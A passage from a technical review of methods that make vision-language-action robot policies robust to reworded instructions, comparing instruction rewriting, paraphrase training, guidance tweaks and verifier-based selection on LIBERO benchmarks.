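One baseline passed the request to π0 unchanged. Another used the same rewriting models with a single generic rule, so comparing against it shows how much the learned rules add. The ranges below are relative gains across three rewriting models.

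| Requests | Success when unchanged | Gain over unchanged requests | Gain over generic rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 24.4% to 26.5% | 23.1% to 29.1% |
| From people | 23.0% | 20.3% to 25.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0% | 16.1% to 20.5% | 4.7% to 7.3% |

For requests from people, π0 improves only from 23% to 28% or 29%, compared with the 36.1% it reached with the standard instructions. Plain rewriting produced part of this gain, although it did not help with the convoluted requests.

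Generic rewriting can reduce success if the user's wording was already good. It lowered the success rate on the standard instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, though this comparison used only twelve sentences.

Watts and Cui repeated the method with π0.5 on LIBERO. Success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten tasks used in fine-tuning and did not change on ten others. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" may explain nearly all of the rise. It raised success by 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 requests. If all nine were among the 100 requests for the fine-tuning tasks, it would raise their average by about 4 points (9 × 45 ÷ 100).

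Other rules had smaller effects. Replacing "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in" gained 2.5 points on roughly 50 requests. When Watts and Cui asked for rules that held in every task, the rewriter changed little and did not improve results. Rules that helped on average worked better, which makes sense because adding "purple" helped π0 in one task and hurt it in another.

The reasoning step takes about 2.5 seconds. Applying the rules takes another 10 seconds with Claude, 17 with Gemini, or 1 to 2 with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that runs locally. This adds a single delay of about 4 to 20 seconds to each request. Qwen's gains in success were close to those of the larger models. A four-second delay is tolerable before a robot clears a table, but too long when someone tells it to stop.

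### When a rewriter changes the request

A rule that changes "dish" to "plate" helps when the plate is the only dish in view. If a serving dish is also on the table, the rule sends the arm to the wrong object. Watts and Cui's first model processes an image of the scene and could detect this problem, but the model that applies the rules receives only the first model's written reasoning.

Success rates reveal some rewriting errors, since a wrong object name should make the arm fail. They reveal far fewer in scenes where the policy would do the usual task anyway. And because every test request was for the standard task, a rewriter could always turn unusual requests into usual ones, such as changing "turn off the stove" to "turn on the stove", without lowering the score.

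Rewriting an instruction is also risky when words are missing. Given "turn ___ at the piano", a rewriter that has to produce a fluent route must either leave out the turn or guess its direction. If it guesses wrong, the agent receives a complete, plausible instruction with no sign that a word was missing.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Watts and Cui report testing whether their rewriters preserve differences between requests. Researchers could test this without a robot by giving the rewriter pairs of requests that differ by one important word, such as "left" and "right", and checking that the two outputs still differ in meaning. Because "dish" and "plate" can be synonyms, pairs that use them should come with an image that contains both objects.

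### Training on several phrasings

Training can instead widen the range of sentences a policy handles, without adding delay when someone uses the robot. Watts and Cui's π0 was trained this way. It came from *From Intention to Execution* (2025), in which a training run took about 17 hours on four H100 processors. Watts and Cui estimate that the varied phrasings improved success on natural requests by a relative 20%, but one-word edits still changed success by up to 61 points.

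Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of training on varied wording. They trained OpenVLA for 2,000 more steps, about an hour, on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, with 210 phrasings in place of the ten standard sentences. A control copy received the same extra training with the standard sentences. Each rate below comes from 250 rollouts.

| Training | Standard sentences | Paraphrases used in training | New paraphrases | Sentence for another task |
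|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Standard sentences only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | Not reported |
| 210 phrasings | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

The control lost nearly as much on paraphrases as the untouched model, so the improvement came from the phrasings and not from the extra steps. This is close to the experiment proposed above to test the memorised-phrasing explanation, and the result supports that explanation. The policy also improved on sentences it had never received, although these were milder rewordings with polite openings and filler.

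The training also worked on LIBERO-Goal, where it reduced the drop in OpenVLA's success on a paraphrase from 36.8 points to 4.0. For the stronger OpenVLA-OFT, the drop went from 10.4 points to zero. However, extra training of either kind lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success with the standard sentences by about 3 points.

These results provide little evidence about new object names. Li and colleagues asked their language model to preserve every object reference, which they give as a reason their losses were smaller than those in LIBERO-Para. Someone who trains a policy this way therefore can't assume that it will handle a new name such as "cooker".

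Paraphrase quality is another concern. A language model had approved all 240 paraphrases used in the tests, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of them changed the task. Leaving those out hardly affected the measured losses. In training, though, a paraphrase that changes the task teaches the policy to carry out the original task when it is told to do something else.

The last column of the table shows the results of a check for this, in which the policy received the sentence for another task but was scored on the original one. The policy almost never succeeded, before or after the training, which shows that it still reacted to the text. The check does not show whether the policy completed the other task, and it did not include small changes such as "left" to "right".

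### Seven phrasings in Greek

Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, added machine-written Greek to the English instructions of a robot policy. When a different model retranslated the ten LIBERO-Goal commands, success in Greek fell by 23.3 points on average over three training runs. Rewording the English commands lowered success by only 3.9 points, or 4.7 when the rewording replaced an object's name in seven of the ten.

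Kirouane and colleagues next trained with seven Greek phrasings per task instead of one, keeping the overall share of Greek the same. This roughly halved the loss. The result applies to Greek, which the policy knew poorly. The losses in English were small, so there was much less to gain there.

Their results also varied widely between repeat runs, so one comparison is not enough. Across runs that differed only in random seed, success on the trained Greek commands was 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2% with one phrasing per task, and 52.0%, 64.8% and 84.8% with seven. The claim of a halved loss is more reliable than these success rates because it compares two sets of commands within the same trained policy.

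In one run, the seven-phrasing policy completed the original task only 3.0% of the time when given Greek sentences for other tasks. As in Li and colleagues' check, this shows that the policy responds to the text. For a policy trained on one phrasing, Kirouane and colleagues also recorded which of the ten goals the arm had reached by the end of each attempt. In 82% of the failed attempts with Greek instructions, the arm had completed a different task. Recording the same information for a policy trained on paraphrases would show whether it follows a changed instruction or only stops doing the original task.

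Keeping robot training from altering the pretrained language model also seemed to help. When Kirouane and colleagues let training alter it, success on Greek instructions fell to between 13.4% and 29.8%. But freezing π0.5's backbone made results worse in LIBERO-Para, so whether freezing helps may depend on the model or on how well the movement module learns to use the frozen vectors.

### More varied descriptions and consistent actions

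*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) describes a method for rewording training instructions in which a vision-language model receives the original instruction and the first image of the demonstration. The model can then write "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop" as well as "pick up the blue coffee mug". This gives the policy practice with descriptions that depend on the scene, which ordinary synonym lists don't provide. However, a description may fit two mugs or refer to the wrong one.

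Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, paraphrase every instruction, move objects, change surroundings and process images differently. They report a score of 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for the best previously published VLA. The combined score doesn't show how much the paraphrases contributed. Singh and Kanjilal both work for the company behind the model.

RobustVLA, a training method from Guo and colleagues, adds a penalty when an edit that keeps the meaning changes the predicted action. Training concentrates on whichever kind of disturbance currently does the most damage. Averaged over all disturbances, success rose by 12.6 points with π0 and 10.4 points with OpenVLA, but most of these disturbances leave the instruction unchanged.

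A policy could avoid such a penalty by ignoring the instruction whenever the scene reveals the task, so this method particularly needs a test with changed targets. The penalty may also be unnecessary, since Li and colleagues added a similar one to their paraphrase training and found no measurable benefit.

### Subtracting what the scene suggests

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combine paraphrase training with a change to how the policy chooses an action. At each decision, the policy makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it. The difference between the two estimates what the text contributed, and the method enlarges it:

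new score = score without text + γ × (score with text − score without text)

Each action's score is its score without text plus γ times the change the text makes, so γ = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Suppose that without text, reaching for the ketchup scores 4.0 and reaching for the milk scores 2.0. With "pick up the milk", the scores are 3.8 and 3.5, so the arm still takes the ketchup. At γ = 1.5, the ketchup scores 4.0 + 1.5 × (−0.2) = 3.7 and the milk scores 2.0 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.25, so the arm takes the milk.

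Zhan and colleagues report that the two parts together raised average success from 52.4% to 82.2% for π0 and from 75.9% to 87.0% for π0.5, in tests that mixed valid instructions with blank ones, "Do something", and sentences with many masked words. The table shows some of π0's results separately, and its last row averages five kinds of rewording on LIBERO-Goal.

| Instruction | π0 | With subtraction | With paraphrase training | With both |
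|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.15% | 90.65% | 94.55% | 93.35% |
| Paraphrased | 91.30% | 89.90% | 93.45% | 91.35% |
| Blank | 25.20% | 63.40% | 41.85% | 69.65% |
| Reworded, Goal suite | 45.08% | 49.32% | 66.80% | 65.52% |

The average rose mainly because the arm completed more tasks when instructions were missing or damaged. π0 hardly improved on ordinary paraphrases, and completing more tasks with a blank instruction is not better instruction-following.

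The formula doesn't explain that rise either. If the instruction is blank, the predictions with and without text should be identical, so there is no difference to enlarge. The extra success may come from a change in training, or the method's "no text" input may differ from a blank sentence. With subtraction, π0's success when told to "do something" also rose, from 26.25% to 62.50%, which conflicts with Zhan and colleagues' own caution that the method may make the robot hesitate on that instruction.

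On the Goal suite, nearly all of π0's gain came from paraphrase training, and adding the subtraction did not help further. π0.5 gained 3.1 points on that suite with both parts. Neither model did well when an elaborate description replaced an object's name. In that case, π0 reached 26.8% and π0.5 reached 30.2% with both parts, about the same as without either part.

The paraphrase training did transfer to wording from a new source. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test sentences instead of ChatGPT, π0.5's average over four kinds of rewording fell from 70.7% to 63.3% without the training, but only from 70.3% to 69.4% with it.

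A high γ is risky because it amplifies any effect of the text, including the effect of a damaged sentence. Zhan and colleagues found that moderate values worked best. They also tested two new combinations of familiar objects and goals, but only after training on demonstrations of those combinations. The subtraction is meant to make the arm follow the text over the scene, but this test does not show whether the arm would follow a changed request without such training.

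### Reading the instruction without the image

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute the problem to how VLAs mix text with a constantly changing image. They ran VLA-Adapter with a paraphrase and replaced the language features entering its last action block with those from the original sentence. This raised success from 60% to 96%. The movement module could therefore still do the task, but the paraphrase had reached it in a form it could not reliably use.

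The method passes the instruction through T5, a text encoder that receives no image and does not change during training. The policy then combines T5's output with the scene, and its movement module learns from scratch to use the new input. For VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, the fixed sentence "perform the task" replaces the original language input. Training uses only the ten standard LIBERO-Goal sentences.

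| Model | LIBERO-Para before | LIBERO-Para after | Original sentences before | Original sentences after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.82% | 70.94% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.47% | 49.12% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.60% | 75.59% | 93.0% | 91.0% |

VLA-Adapter's gain is large for a method that uses no paraphrases in training. Adding T5 while keeping the original language input raised its score to only 47.31%, so the new encoder alone was not enough. π0.5 gained just 2 points. Doubling its training brought success on the original sentences to 96.0% but barely changed the paraphrase score.

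Even the 2-point gain for π0.5 may not come from T5. When Yin and Zhang gave T5 a sentence for another task but kept the correct sentence in the original language input, the policy still succeeded 74.0% of the time. When they gave the wrong sentence to the original input instead, success fell to 2.88%. π0.5 was still using its own language model, and the small gain could have come from retraining the movement module.

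The modified π0.5 scores 70.4 on PRIDE, slightly above Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 69.2, although its plain success rate is slightly lower. Yin and Zhang also give the formula for PRIDE, which matches the one inferred earlier from Kim and colleagues' description.

Yin and Zhang take the same idea further in ParaVLA, a small model that keeps text and images apart until the movement module. It succeeded 92% of the time with the original sentences and 91% with one hand-written paraphrase of each. Those paraphrases mostly keep the objects' names. On the full LIBERO-Para set, which often changes them, ParaVLA scored 72.5%, about 20 points lower than with the original sentences. It runs T5 only once per task, so T5 adds no work at each step. Larger vision models did not improve ParaVLA as much as Yin and Zhang had hoped.

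Because these tests use LIBERO-Goal, the modified policies must still use the text to choose a task. However, the tests cover only the ten trained tasks, and the arm might still respond to a new request by doing the most similar trained task. In a small real-robot trial with six tasks in one scene, the modified VLA-Adapter succeeded 50% of the time with trained sentences and 40% with paraphrases. The unmodified version failed every attempt with both, so the trial shows better task selection but can't show how much the modification reduced the drop in success caused by rewording.

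### Choosing among several wordings at every step

A policy can also try several wordings. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA three paraphrases of the instruction at every step and executed whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two, much like a majority vote. On LIBERO-Spatial, this succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase and 85.6% for the standard wording. The gain over a single paraphrase could be due to chance.

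Their explanation separates two kinds of error. Suppose that paraphrase k shifts the action away from the correct one by a fixed bias b(k), and that random noise of average squared size V comes on top. If K paraphrases have independent noise and the robot executes their average action, then

expected squared error = |average of b(1) to b(K)|² + V ÷ K

More paraphrases shrink the second term. The first shrinks only if the biases cancel, which they don't if every paraphrase weakens the policy's understanding of the task in the same way. Choosing the policy's most confident action, which scored 57.6%, did not solve this either. OpenVLA-OFT also took about three times as long to process four wordings as one.

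CoVer replaces the vote with a separately trained model, called a verifier. The paper that introduced it, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), reports substantial improvements in simulation and on real robots, especially under unfamiliar conditions. In Watts and Cui's tests, CoVer generated eight rewordings and five actions for each at every step, and the verifier picked the best of the 40 pairs.

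Watts and Cui compared it with their two baselines on the twelve held-out π0 tasks.

| Requests | Unchanged | Generic rewriting | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5% | 24.3% | 21.6% |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0% | 28.8% | 22.8% |
| Standard | 36.1% | 30.5% | 26.4% |

CoVer came last on all three sets despite using far more computation. Watts and Cui were testing a rival to their own method, but they took some care to make the comparison fair. With the verifier switched off, CoVer's software reproduced its published baseline results. They also reached the same conclusion using CoVer's original measure, which counts a task as done the first time it succeeds. They give no p-values for this comparison, and the gaps on the first two sets are only about 3 points.

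The π0 policy in this test had already trained on varied phrasings, so choosing among rewordings may have helped it less than it would help another policy. A verifier could in principle also reject an action that suits the scene but not the request, which would make a robot more responsive to changes in the request as well as steadier across rewordings. Watts and Cui's comparison does not test this because it includes no changed requests.
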